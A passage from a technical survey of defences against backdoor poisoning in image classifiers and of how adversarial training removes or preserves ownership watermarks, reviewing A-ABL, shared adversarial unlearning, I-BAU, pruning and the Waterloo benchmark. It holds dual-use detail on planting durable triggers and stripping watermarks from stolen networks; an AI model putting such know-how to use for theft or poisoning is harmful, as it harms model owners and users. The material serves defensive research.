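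Patch backdoors were harder to defend against. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, using either a noisy checkerboard or a small Firefox logo. Without a defence, the checkerboard succeeded 69.89% of the time and the logo 79.68%. Training on simulated attacks with random noise patches reduced the checkerboard's rate to 29.77% but the logo's only to 66.06%, so the network had mostly learned to ignore noise. Using patches cut from other training pictures instead reduced the rates to 25.80% and 25.62%. This version is the same as CutMix, and it barely reduced accuracy or lengthened training.

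Geiping and colleagues also searched for the worst patch contents at each step, as in adversarial training. This took about six hours instead of 17 minutes and left success rates of 62.70% and 79.86%. Random patches had done better, the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found for noise and distortions. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the search may have had an unsuitable objective, or that it should also have optimised the patch's position and shape.

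### Filtering the data before training

Zhao and Wressnegger deal with patches by removing the pictures that carry them. Their method, A-ABL, relies on patched pictures being resistant to small adversarial perturbations.

A-ABL first trains a network normally for 20 epochs on all the data. It then attacks every training picture with five small steps, within an L∞ budget of 2/255, and discards those whose loss stays low. A standard statistical rule for separating two clusters sets the cut-off, so the defender doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate. Finally, A-ABL trains a new network from scratch on the remaining pictures, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. The table shows what each stage contributes on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pictures poisoned at the start. IAB is an attack whose trigger varies from picture to picture.

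| Trigger | Poison left after filtering | Success: filtering, ordinary training | Success: adversarial training only | Success: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100% | 1.26% |
| IAB | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Hello Kitty | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

Filtering stops the patch attack, which adversarial training does not, and adversarial training stops the blended-image and warping attacks that get past the filter. Stopping IAB took both stages, because about 130 of its poisoned images survived the filter, enough to plant the backdoor under ordinary training but not under adversarial training.

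A-ABL reduced the average attack success rate across seven attacks to 3.00%, compared with 59.19% for adversarial training alone. Average clean accuracy was 82.90%, half a percentage point lower, and accuracy under PGD was 47.15%, half a point higher. A-ABL also worked against the patch at poisoning rates of 10% and 20%, where composite training had done poorly or had not been tested. It was less effective against WaNet at a 20% poisoning rate, with an attack success rate of 14.28% and a clean accuracy of only 72.17%.

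In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yin, Wang and colleagues use adversarial examples to correct the poisoned dataset. They train a network on the whole dataset, attack each picture with PGD and count the steps needed to change the network's prediction. Poisoned pictures tend to need more steps. For at least 40% of them, the new prediction is the picture's true class, perhaps because the perturbation disables the trigger, so the network relies on the rest of the picture.

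The method relabels the 20% of pictures with the highest counts, using these new answers, and retrains the network. If clean accuracy falls, it repeats this with a smaller share. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.73% to 0.33% and clean accuracy from 86.8% to 85.0%. It was less effective when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

These figures are better than A-ABL's, but Yin and colleagues use adversarial examples only to find and relabel the poisoned data. They train the final network without adversarial training, so there is no reason to expect it to resist adversarial attacks, and they report no accuracy under such attacks. A-ABL gives up clean accuracy to protect against both backdoors and adversarial attacks.

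The two papers also report conflicting results. Yin and colleagues found that WaNet images take more steps to change than patched ones, whereas Zhao and Wressnegger found them much more fragile. Both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Yin and colleagues trained without random crops and flips because these can weaken a backdoor. That choice may have affected how firmly the networks learned each trigger.

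A defender who cares only about backdoors may not need adversarial examples. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) trained a network to learn the backdoor and forget everything else, used that network to pick out the poisoned images, and then trained normally on the rest. This kept the attack success rate below 2% in the worst case, with little loss of clean accuracy.

### Triggers designed to survive the training

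In the preprint, Gao and colleagues tested one attack in which the attacker knows about the defence and chooses the trigger to suit it. The attacker adds small perturbations to 500 correctly labelled pictures. To craft them, the attacker uses gradient matching and repeatedly retrains a network adversarially to predict what the victim will learn. The trigger patch appears only at test time. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the attack succeeded 48.68% of the time against ordinary training and 2.49% against L∞ adversarial training at 8/255.

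This is weak evidence that the defence withstands an informed attacker. The attack failed half the time even against an undefended network, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the optimisation was too hard. An attacker facing L∞ training at 8/255 could instead have put an ordinary checkerboard on the training pictures and succeeded almost every time. Gao and colleagues did not try an attack designed against spatial or composite training, the versions that stop patches.

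Attackers already have ways to make triggers withstand changes in position. Turner and colleagues copied their pattern into all four corners of the image so that random cropping and flipping would not hide it. Spatial training still removed this backdoor, but Turner's group had not designed it to survive distortion. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) shows that a fixed trigger can fail when it appears in a different place at test time, and describes how to make an attack robust to this.

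An obvious test would be a larger patch in one bright colour. Gao and colleagues used 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 patches with checkerboard or random patterns. A shift of less than a pixel can blur the many sharp edges in these patterns, but it changes nothing inside a plain patch. The L∞ half of composite training can change each colour value by only 4 levels.

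## Shared adversarial unlearning: removing a backdoor from a trained network

Gao's composite training and Zhao and Wressnegger's filtering method both require training from scratch, so they don't help someone who has only a downloaded, already trained network and perhaps a few thousand clean images. Wei and colleagues developed shared adversarial unlearning for this situation. It fine-tunes the network against adversarial examples, concentrating on those that fool the original network and the repaired one in the same way. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average success rate of seven backdoor attacks from 96.91% to 2.51% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

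### Earlier changes to the min-max problem

The method builds on the finding that a backdoored network's adversarial examples resemble triggered pictures. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) measured this resemblance in the network's last convolutional layer in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, an earlier version of the study that made the finding. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the distance between the activations for triggered pictures and for adversarial examples was 48.13 when the examples came from a clean network and 15.85 when they came from the backdoored one. For a patch trigger, the distance fell only from 102.58 to 85.11, so the resemblance is much closer for some triggers than for others.

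Their proof for linear classifiers may explain the resemblance. Suppose the trigger is a pattern $P$ that has nothing in common with the clean pictures. Training on poisoned data then adds a positive multiple of $P$ to the weights for the target class, and a zero or negative multiple to those for every other class. The gradient an attacker follows is a combination of these weights, so the attack tends to add some of $P$ to the picture.

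Mu and colleagues keep the basic min-max problem but solve the inner maximisation only once. They fine-tune the network on adversarial examples made against the original backdoored network, and don't renew them as the network changes. On CIFAR-10, this left an average success rate of 2.40% across five attacks, compared with 14.50% after plain fine-tuning.

The method of Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU, uses a single perturbation δ for all the pictures and also changes how the weights are updated. If $H(\delta,\theta)$ is the average loss and $\delta(\theta)$ is the perturbation found for weights θ, the full gradient is

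$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta}$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the search has found the true maximum, but the search for a universal perturbation often stops well short of it. The second term accounts for how the perturbation would shift as the weights change, and I-BAU approximates it with a few steps of an iterative solver. With 100 clean pictures, I-BAU reduced the success rate of one visible trigger on CIFAR-10 from 99.96% to 4.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. Chai and Chen had less success with I-BAU. They also used 100 pictures and the same kind of trigger, but the trigger's success rate after treatment was still 30.25% on a small network and 38.82% on a larger one.

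Adversarial neuron pruning perturbs the network instead of the picture. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, noticed that neurons serving a backdoor are almost silent on clean pictures, but that slightly scaling up their weights can activate them without the trigger. Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights $w$, and solve

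$$\min_{m} \Big[\alpha\,\ell(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $b$ stands for the neurons' biases, δ and ξ are the perturbations, and ⊙ multiplies neuron by neuron. The method then deletes every neuron whose mask falls below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights, so the method has few masks to learn and needs little data. With 500 clean pictures, it reduced the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 by 96.44 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.47 percentage points.

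Chai and Chen's adversarial weight masking was a response to the poor results of neuron pruning on very small datasets. It gives every weight its own mask, which can stay at an intermediate value instead of ending up as 0 or 1. The inner step looks for one perturbation Δ shared by all the pictures, as in I-BAU:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^d} \Big[\alpha\,\ell\big(f_{m\odot\theta}(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\Delta\|_1 \le \tau} \ell\big(f_{m\odot\theta}(x+\Delta),y\big) + \gamma\|m\|_1\Big]$$

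The last term pushes the masks towards zero. With one picture per class, ten in all, the average success rate of five attacks was 9.8% after weight masking, about 36% after neuron pruning and 95.8% after I-BAU. Chai and Chen include pictures from the target class when they calculate this rate, so about 10% means that the backdoor has gone. Weight masking reduced clean accuracy a lot, from 88% to 75%, but the other two methods reduced it more.

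### Why ordinary adversarial examples are a loose fit

Wei and colleagues ask which adversarial examples a defender actually needs. They call the attack success rate the backdoor risk. The adversarial risk is the share of the same clean pictures, those outside the target class, that the network misclassifies under at least one permitted change. If adding the trigger is a permitted change, every triggered picture that works is also an adversarial example, and so

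$$R_{\text{backdoor}} \le R_{\text{adversarial}}$$

Reducing the adversarial risk to zero would therefore remove the backdoor. But most adversarial examples may be unrelated to the backdoor. When Wei and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a backdoored Tiny ImageNet network, they found a gap of 96.41 points between the adversarial risk and the backdoor risk. The backdoor risk also fluctuated during training, and clean accuracy fell substantially.

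To narrow the gap, shared adversarial unlearning compares the network under repair with the original. Suppose the target class is "bird", and the network under repair classifies an altered picture of a truck as a bird. The original network could respond to the same picture in three ways.

| Original network's answer | Answer of the network under repair | Could this be a triggered picture that still works? |
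|---|---|---|
| "truck" | "bird" | No |
| "ship" | "bird" | No |
| "bird" | "bird" | Yes |

The original network classified the truck as "bird" when it carried the trigger. An altered truck that the original network classifies as anything else cannot be that picture. Writing $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $f$ for the class a network chooses, a shared adversarial example is an altered picture $x'$ for which

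$$f_\theta(x') = f_{\theta_0}(x') \neq y$$

Every triggered picture that fooled the original network and still fools the repaired one is a shared adversarial example, because both networks make the same mistake on it. Not every shared example involves the trigger, since both networks can make the same mistake for other reasons. The two networks are identical at the start of the repair, so every adversarial example is shared. The distinction between shared and unshared examples begins to matter as the networks' answers diverge.

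Wei and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the backdoor risk than the full adversarial risk. Their bound counts only shared examples for pictures on which the trigger originally worked. It counts every adversarial example for the remaining pictures, so that the repair cannot create a new weakness. A defender can't tell the two groups apart and has to assume the trigger worked on every picture. This assumption adds an error of at most one minus the original success rate, or 3 percentage points for a backdoor that works 97% of the time. The defender doesn't know the target class either, so the method uses all the clean pictures.

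### The two-level optimisation

The method begins with two copies of the backdoored network. One stays fixed as a reference, and the other undergoes repair as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean pictures and start a perturbation for each.
2. Use five PGD steps to find a change that makes both networks wrong in the same way, moving each pixel value by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Record the reference network's answer to each altered picture, $\tilde{y}$.
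4. Update the network under repair so that it classifies the clean pictures correctly and gives less probability to $\tilde{y}$ on the altered ones, wherever $\tilde{y}$ is wrong.
5. Repeat with new batches and new perturbations.

In the second step, the search maximises

$$\frac{\lambda_3}{2}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\ell\big(f_{\theta_0}(x'),y\big)\Big] - \lambda_4\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(x'),\,p_{\theta_0}(x')\big)$$

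The bracket grows as the two networks move away from the correct label. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two networks' class probabilities $p$ differ and is zero when they are identical. Wei and colleagues set $\lambda_3$ to 0.01 and $\lambda_4$ to 1. The small $\lambda_3$ presumably keeps the losses from outweighing the divergence, since the losses can grow without limit and the divergence cannot exceed log 2.

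The fourth step minimises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}\neq y]\,\log\big(1-p_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x')\big)$$

Here the network is trained to predict the correct label only for the clean picture. For $x'$, its prediction just has to differ from the reference's, so if the reference predicts "bird", then "truck" and "ship" are both acceptable. Ordinary adversarial training would use the correct label for $x'$.

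The small clean set causes problems for batch normalisation, as mixing clean and adversarial pictures did in Kurakin's experiment. So Wei and colleagues keep the batch normalisation averages fixed during the repair, and do the same for I-BAU and ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

### Results against other removal methods

The main tests used an 18-layer residual network, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Each defender had clean pictures equal in number to 5% of the training set. The attacks on CIFAR-10 were a patch, a Hello Kitty image blended in at 20%, stripes on correctly labelled pictures, a smoothed low-frequency pattern, WaNet, and two attacks that vary the trigger from picture to picture (IAB and SSBA). The Tiny ImageNet tests used the same attacks except the stripes. The table gives averages over the attacks.

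| Method | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Tiny ImageNet clean accuracy | Tiny ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.04% | 96.91% | 56.28% | 99.06% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.75% | 52.31% | 52.44% | 74.48% |
| Neural attention distillation | 91.81% | 37.20% | 46.49% | 34.23% |
| Pruning by activation patterns | 89.90% | 34.26% | 53.18% | 29.33% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 90.69% | 32.84% | 41.33% | 20.83% |
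| Neural Cleanse | 90.57% | 29.96% | 53.18% | 38.78% |
| I-BAU | 88.87% | 15.32% | 52.62% | 84.18% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 90.41% | 2.51% | 52.51% | 14.62% |

On CIFAR-10, no attack succeeded more than 6.14% of the time after shared adversarial unlearning. On Tiny ImageNet, attacks succeeded 14.62% of the time on average, almost entirely because of WaNet, which still worked 85.75% of the time. The other five attacks averaged 0.4%. Neural Cleanse reduced WaNet's success rate on Tiny ImageNet to 0.23%, but it returns the network unchanged if it finds no trigger, as it did for the blended image and the stripes on CIFAR-10.

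The results were similar when attackers poisoned more of the data. With half the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the patch attack's success rate fell from 98.39% to 2.31%. The method also reduced the average success rate from 96.52% to 2.44% on three networks that Wei and colleagues had trained adversarially on poisoned data.

However, the trigger can still cause errors when the attack success rate is low. In a test with a different network, VGG19, the repaired CIFAR-10 classifier assigned 0.08% of patched pictures to the target class, but it classified only 32.77% of them correctly, compared with 86.71% of clean pictures. When the network was repaired with Neural Cleanse instead, it classified 88.01% of patched pictures correctly. Shared adversarial unlearning probably has lower accuracy on patched pictures because its loss for altered pictures rewards any answer that differs from the original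 network's.

The method also needs a reasonable amount of clean data. Against the patch on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.31% with 2,500 pictures, 83.04% with 500 and 51.43% with ten. The attack success rate stayed low with 2,500 and 500 pictures but rose to 14.38% with ten. Chai and Chen's weight masking kept 76.46% clean accuracy with ten pictures on a similar network, so it looks like the better choice for a defender with very little data.

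### Comparison with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues' method differs from ordinary adversarial fine-tuning in how it finds the altered pictures and in the loss it applies to them. They tested the four combinations of search method and loss on Tiny ImageNet, running each five times for 20 epochs. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Altered pictures | Loss | Patch | Blended image | Low-frequency pattern |
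|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.66% / 2.48% | 46.39% / 38.03% | 46.69% / 13.68% |
| Ordinary | Shared | 53.05% / 28.57% | 53.16% / 69.22% | 52.57% / 68.65% |
| Shared | Ordinary | 37.21% / 0.30% | 38.35% / 1.77% | 36.68% / 0.17% |
| Shared | Shared | 50.60% / 0.27% | 51.47% / 1.02% | 51.31% / 0.72% |

Shared examples remove the backdoor with either loss, but combining them with the ordinary loss lowers clean accuracy by about 19 points. Using the shared loss instead recovers most of that accuracy, perhaps because it constrains the network less. The shared loss does badly with ordinary examples. Its formula suggests this is because the term for an altered picture is zero if the picture fools only the network under repair, since the reference answer is then correct.

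This comparison may understate how well ordinary adversarial fine-tuning works, because it used the same settings as the new method, including the large budget of 0.2. Mu and colleagues chose their settings separately for each backdoor and reduced attack success on Tiny ImageNet to 1.65% for a patch and 4.19% for a blended image, while losing about five points of clean accuracy. They used enlarged pictures and a different network, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but ordinary adversarial examples can probably reduce attack success for the blended image below 38.03%.

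### Triggers outside the perturbation budget

The proof assumes that the trigger is one of the permitted changes. The white patch exceeds even the large budget of 0.2, but the method still removes it. Wei and colleagues suggest that some shared adversarial examples affect the network in much the same way as the trigger, even though they look different. In one example, the internal activations for a patched picture were closer to those for a shared adversarial example (a distance of 38.75) than to those for an unshared one (80.55).

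They blame the WaNet failure on the size of the trigger. Size can't be the whole explanation, because SSBA's trigger is larger than WaNet's on Tiny ImageNet, averaging 0.43 against 0.348, yet its success rate fell to 0.11%. The kind of change seems to matter too. When they replaced changes in colour with small distortions, using Gao's settings, WaNet's success rate fell to 0.70%, but the patch's went back up to 99.81% and SSBA's to 79.72%. This is surprising, because distortions removed patches when Gao and colleagues trained from scratch.

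A defender who doesn't know the trigger can use several kinds of perturbation. For each batch, Wei and colleagues chose at random between distortions and colour changes limited in the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. All three attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, but clean accuracy was two to four points lower than with L∞ changes alone.

After the standard version of the method, the low-frequency pattern still worked 44.27% of the time on Tiny ImageNet when 5% of the data was poisoned, compared with 0.97% when 10% was poisoned. This failure remains unexplained, and it means a defender can't assume that a backdoor planted with fewer pictures is easier to remove.

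### Whether removal lasts

All these success rates were measured immediately after the network was repaired. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that several removal methods, including I-BAU and adversarial neuron pruning, can leave a backdoor recoverable even when its success rate is very low.

Min and colleagues attribute this to repaired weights that remain too close to the original ones. Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, calculates each update at a point part of the way back towards the backdoored network:

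$$\min_\theta \; \ell\Big(f_{\theta+\rho d}(x),\,y\Big), \qquad d = \frac{\theta_0-\theta}{\|\theta_0-\theta\|}$$

The network has to classify pictures correctly even after its weights move a distance ρ towards $\theta_0$, which drives the solution further from $\theta_0$. The training uses clean pictures and pictures with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. A larger ρ makes the repair more durable but lowers clean accuracy, so Min and colleagues choose ρ to keep clean accuracy above a set level.

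On CIFAR-10, path-aware minimisation reduced the backdoor's average success rate to 2.24%, but it rose to 4.55% when the researchers tried to restore the backdoor. Clean accuracy was 92.68%, about two points lower than before the repair. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate rose from 1.56% to 7.48%. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger, which a defender normally cannot do. Its success rate rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%, so lasting removal is possible when the defender knows the exact trigger.

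A later paper, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), tested path-aware minimisation on vision transformers and suggests that it is only a partial solution. The repairs lasted against patch, WaNet and IAB attacks, but not reliably against stripe, Refool or Narcissus attacks. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, came close to an idealised form of unlearning and was the only one whose repairs lasted against attackers who had adapted to the defence. That result comes from the method's developers, so it needs an independent test.

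Min and colleagues did not include shared adversarial unlearning in their tests, and Wei and colleagues measured only the success rate after repair, so it is still unknown whether the method's results last. They may not, because the network can satisfy the method's loss by answering "ship" instead of "bird" without learning to ignore the trigger.

### How much of the success is due to adversarial training

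Plain fine-tuning can remove much of a backdoor's effect. In Wu and Wang's tests on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning at a high learning rate reduced the average attack success rate from 97.6% to 3.0%, compared with 1.2% for adversarial neuron pruning. But it lowered clean accuracy by seven points, while pruning lowered it by one and a half. At half that learning rate, a blended-image trigger still worked 47.17% of the time after fine-tuning. On this dataset, the adversarial part of the method mostly made removal more dependable and less damaging to clean accuracy.

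Chai and Chen's experiments support the same conclusion. Starting with neuron pruning, they added the parts of their method one at a time, using ten clean images. Soft masks on individual weights reduced the average attack success rate from about 36% to 12%. Searching for a shared input perturbation barely changed the attack success rate but raised clean accuracy from 67% to 76%, a benefit that measuring attack success alone would miss.

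In the Tiny ImageNet comparison, the three attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time on average without a defence, 18.1% after ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 0.7% after shared adversarial unlearning. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning thus achieved about four fifths of the total reduction. Plain fine-tuning would have achieved some of that, but Wei and colleagues did not include it in this comparison. The shared examples and their loss account for roughly the remaining fifth, and also for four or five points of clean accuracy.

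That improvement depends on the original network giving the wrong answer when the trigger is present, not on guessing what the trigger looks like. Almost any backdoor worth removing meets this condition. I-BAU makes the stronger assumption that one added pattern works on every picture. On CIFAR-10, IAB, whose trigger varies from picture to picture, still succeeded 63.36% of the time after I-BAU. That assumption can't explain all of I-BAU's failures, though, because on Tiny ImageNet a fixed patch also still worked 98.31% of the time.

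The most important assumption of Wei and colleagues' method, which ordinary adversarial training also makes, is that the permitted changes include the trigger or something that affects the network in the same way. The permitted changes included something with the same effect as the patch, but they included neither WaNet's trigger on Tiny ImageNet nor an equivalent until Wei and colleagues added distortions to the search.

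## The Waterloo benchmark: adversarial training against eleven ownership watermarks

Lukas and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, tested 29 removal methods against eleven ownership watermarking schemes, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Two of the methods were forms of adversarial training. Adversarial training removed one watermark, Blackmarks, that had survived a less computationally demanding method on ImageNet. For the other schemes, it seems to have offered little advantage over methods that need less computation, although the published results are limited.

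### Four families of watermark

The eleven schemes differ in where they put the mark and in whether the owner needs a finished network to create the secret key.

| Family | Schemes | What carries the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model-independent | Adi, Content, Noise, Unrelated | Answers to key images chosen without using the network |
| Model-dependent | Frontier Stitching, Blackmarks, Jia | Answers to key images made with the help of the trained network |
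| Parameter-encoding | Uchida, DeepMarks, DeepSigns | Weights or internal activations |
| Active | DAWN | Wrong answers to a few of the customers' queries |

Content is a dirty-label patch backdoor in which the owner puts a white square on pictures of one class and labels them as another. Noise replaces the square with a secret noise pattern. Unrelated uses pictures from outside the network's task, such as handwritten characters for a network that classifies animals and vehicles. Jia's scheme also has a trigger, but it trains the network to represent marked and ordinary pictures in similar ways, so a copy that learns the ordinary task tends to learn the mark too.

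DAWN is for networks that customers can only query. It returns a wrong label for a small share of queries, 1% or 2% in these tests, and records those queries and their labels. A copy trained on the answers will also reproduce the wrong labels.

### When a mark counts as removed

A removal method succeeds if the copy's watermark accuracy falls below the decision threshold and its clean accuracy is no more than five percentage points below the marked network's. The marked networks scored about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet, so a copy had to reach roughly 89% on CIFAR-10 or 70% on ImageNet.

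The robust networks in Bunzel's comparison lost more than five points of accuracy on average, so standard adversarial training would often fail the accuracy condition even if it removed the watermark. A thief therefore needs a milder version.

On ImageNet, the decision threshold was 0.7% for Adi's key images and 81% for Blackmarks. To compare schemes, Lukas and colleagues convert a watermark accuracy $x$ into a score that takes the scheme's threshold $\tau$ into account:

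$$S(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{x + 1 - 2\tau}{2(1-\tau)}\right)$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0.5 is exactly at the threshold.

Both sides also have settings to choose, and a scheme could look weak merely because the researchers embedded it badly. Lukas and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a game. They run every attack setting $a$ against every watermark setting $d$ and record a payoff $V(d,a)$, which is the copy's clean accuracy if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails. The result they report for each scheme is

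$$\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\; V(d,a)$$

Suppose a thief can keep 93% accuracy when removing a weakly embedded watermark, but only 90% when removing a strongly embedded one. The owner will choose the strong version, and the benchmark will record a successful attack at 90% accuracy. Lukas and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice. The formula doesn't always guarantee that, but it does match the real order of events, in which the owner chooses first and the thief responds.

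The game favours the thief by letting both players know every payoff. A real thief has no key and can't check whether the mark has gone. When a scheme fails in this benchmark, at least one setting of the attack defeats it, but a real thief might not know which one.

### Two forms of adversarial training

In adversarial fine-tuning, the thief starts from the stolen network, makes PGD examples equal in number to about 10% of the training set, adds each one to the data twice, and trains for five epochs. Lukas and colleagues appear to have made these examples once, before training, as Mu and colleagues did for backdoors.

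PGD took up to 40 steps, with budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25. Lukas and colleagues don't state the norm. If it was L∞ on a 0–1 scale, these budgets were about 0.3, 3 and 8 times the usual 8/255.

Adversarial training from scratch also uses adversarial examples, but the thief trains a new network on the watermarked network's outputs, which takes more data. Lukas and colleagues gave the thief the whole training set without its labels for this method, and a third of the set for methods that modify the stolen network.

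### Blackmarks

*BlackMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) hides a string of bits in a network's answers. It first divides the classes into two groups according to the network's average outputs for each class. Any answer from one group then stands for 0, and any from the other for 1.

To encode a 0, the owner takes a picture from a class in the 0 group and perturbs it adversarially until the network assigns it to a class in the 1 group. The owner then fine-tunes the network to assign the altered picture to its original class, with an extra loss term that penalises answers from the wrong group. The owner makes ten times as many key images as needed and keeps only those that the marked network gets right and several unmarked networks get wrong.

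On ImageNet, Blackmarks was one of two schemes that survived transfer learning, the most effective attack overall, but Lukas and colleagues report that Blackmarks did not survive adversarial training. They probably mean adversarial training from scratch, because they mention this while discussing attacks that train a new copy of the model.

The result is puzzling because planting this mark is much like adversarial training. Chen and colleagues noted the resemblance and found that marking a network made it more resistant to adversarial attacks. A thief who trains a stolen copy on correctly labelled adversarial examples should, if anything, teach it to give the answers the owner checks for.

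A few things may explain this. Chen and colleagues let the key images differ from the originals by up to 0.5 per pixel value, twice the largest change allowed in the thief's training, so resistance to the thief's examples may not extend to the key images. They also selected key images that unmarked networks get wrong, which makes a copy less likely to get them right without inheriting the mark. And the threshold is so high that an ImageNet copy could match 80% of the message and still count as unmarked, so the mark may have faded only slightly.

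This is hard to settle from the published results. The benchmark's summary table leaves out both forms of adversarial training, and it seems to contradict the text about Blackmarks. According to the text, Blackmarks is robust to retraining, in which the thief trains a new network on the marked network's answers, without adversarial examples. In the table, retraining removes Blackmarks on both datasets.

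For ImageNet, the text is probably right. Lukas and colleagues skipped adversarial training from scratch there for any mark that transfer learning or retraining had already removed. If retraining had removed Blackmarks, they would have had no reason to try adversarial training on it. The table also lists Frontier Stitching, in the next column, as surviving retraining on ImageNet, so two entries may be swapped.

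The same rule means that Lukas and colleagues probably tested adversarial training from scratch on only one scheme on ImageNet, since the other ten had already failed. For CIFAR-10, they say only that the method's results were similar to those of transfer learning.

They promised the full results as an interactive graph on a university web page. The public description of their code, *Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox*, explains how to rerun the experiments but gives no results. The paper doesn't give Blackmarks's watermark accuracy after adversarial training, or the results of adversarial fine-tuning for each scheme. Someone with enough computing power could obtain both by running the code.

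### Transfer learning as the cheaper attack

In transfer learning, the thief takes a network that someone else trained on different images and adapts it using the stolen network's outputs. On ImageNet, this removed every watermark except Noise and Blackmarks. It took 23 hours and about $10 of computing, compared with 100 hours and $43 to train an ordinary network from scratch. Adversarial training from scratch costs even more, because the thief also has to generate the adversarial examples.

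Lukas and colleagues say that transfer learning removed all eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10. But in their table, DAWN survived transfer learning, and they also say that only one attack, designed specifically for DAWN, removed it on CIFAR-10. No single method removed every watermark on ImageNet. Transfer learning combined with one other method removed all eleven on both datasets.

Jia's mark survived retraining but not transfer learning. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark is in the network's low-level features, such as detectors for edges and textures. A network retrained from scratch has to learn these features from the marked network's outputs, whereas transfer learning starts with features an unmarked network has already learned.

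Retraining is also the natural control for adversarial training from scratch, because it is the same procedure without the adversarial examples. Retraining alone removed most of the watermarks. The adversarial examples seem to have made the difference in only one reported case, Blackmarks on ImageNet, and the text and the table disagree about that case.

### Frontier Stitching and false accusations

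With one of the eleven schemes, adversarial training can make an unmarked network look like a stolen copy. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, wanted a mark that an owner could check by querying a suspect network and that would barely affect its accuracy. They chose key images close to the boundaries between classes, where a small adjustment to the network is enough to change its answer. The owner proceeds as follows:

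1. Alter some training pictures with FGSM, using the network that needs a mark.
2. Keep equal numbers of altered pictures that the network gets wrong and that it still gets right.
3. Label each one with the correct class of the original picture.
4. Fine-tune the network until it classifies all of them correctly.
5. To check a suspect network, submit these key images and count the errors.

The pictures that the network already got right limit how far the boundaries move in step 4. The ones it got wrong serve as the watermark, because an ordinary network should also get many of them wrong.

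Step 4 is a small amount of adversarial training. It teaches the marked network to correctly classify a particular set of adversarial examples, which an ordinary network can't do. Proper adversarial training teaches a network to do this for adversarial examples in general. A company that has never seen the marked network could therefore train its own robust network, and the owner's test would wrongly identify it as a copy.

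Le Merrer and colleagues set their threshold by assuming that an unmarked network has an even chance of getting each key image right. With 100 key images, the probability of making $\theta$ errors or fewer is then

$$2^{-100}\sum_{z=0}^{\theta}\binom{100}{z}$$

The procedure declares a suspect network to be a copy if it makes fewer than 42 errors. This threshold is meant to keep the chance of misidentifying an unmarked network below 5%.

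A robust network could easily pass the ownership test. Le Merrer and colleagues worked on MNIST, and the key images they show have a perturbation budget of 0.1. Weng's adversarially trained MNIST network classified more than 93% of images correctly under PGD at three times that budget, and FGSM examples made for a different network should be easier. A network like Weng's would probably make fewer than ten errors on 100 key images, so the owner would wrongly identify it as a copy.

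Lukas and colleagues say the threshold has to be high enough to avoid such mistakes. They tested unmarked networks and arrived at thresholds of 53% correct answers for CIFAR-10 and 72% for ImageNet. The original rule requires only 59%, so on ImageNet it would wrongly flag too many unmarked networks even without adversarial training. But the 20 networks behind the ImageNet figure were standard pretrained models, so 72% may still be too low for a robust network. Raising the threshold to 95% would protect more honest developers, but a thief would then need to cause only six errors in 100 to avoid detection.

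A thief who adversarially trains a stolen network that carries this watermark is likely to leave the evidence of ownership intact. Blackmarks should in principle survive too, which makes its reported removal more surprising.

Gluch, Turan and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learning task allows at least one of three things: a backdoor-based watermark, a defence against adversarial attacks, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack is an efficient way to produce queries that look like ordinary data but fool every efficient defender. The theorem applies to language tasks as well as images. However, a task may allow both a watermark and a defence, so an owner can't use the theorem to determine whether adversarial training would remove a particular mark.

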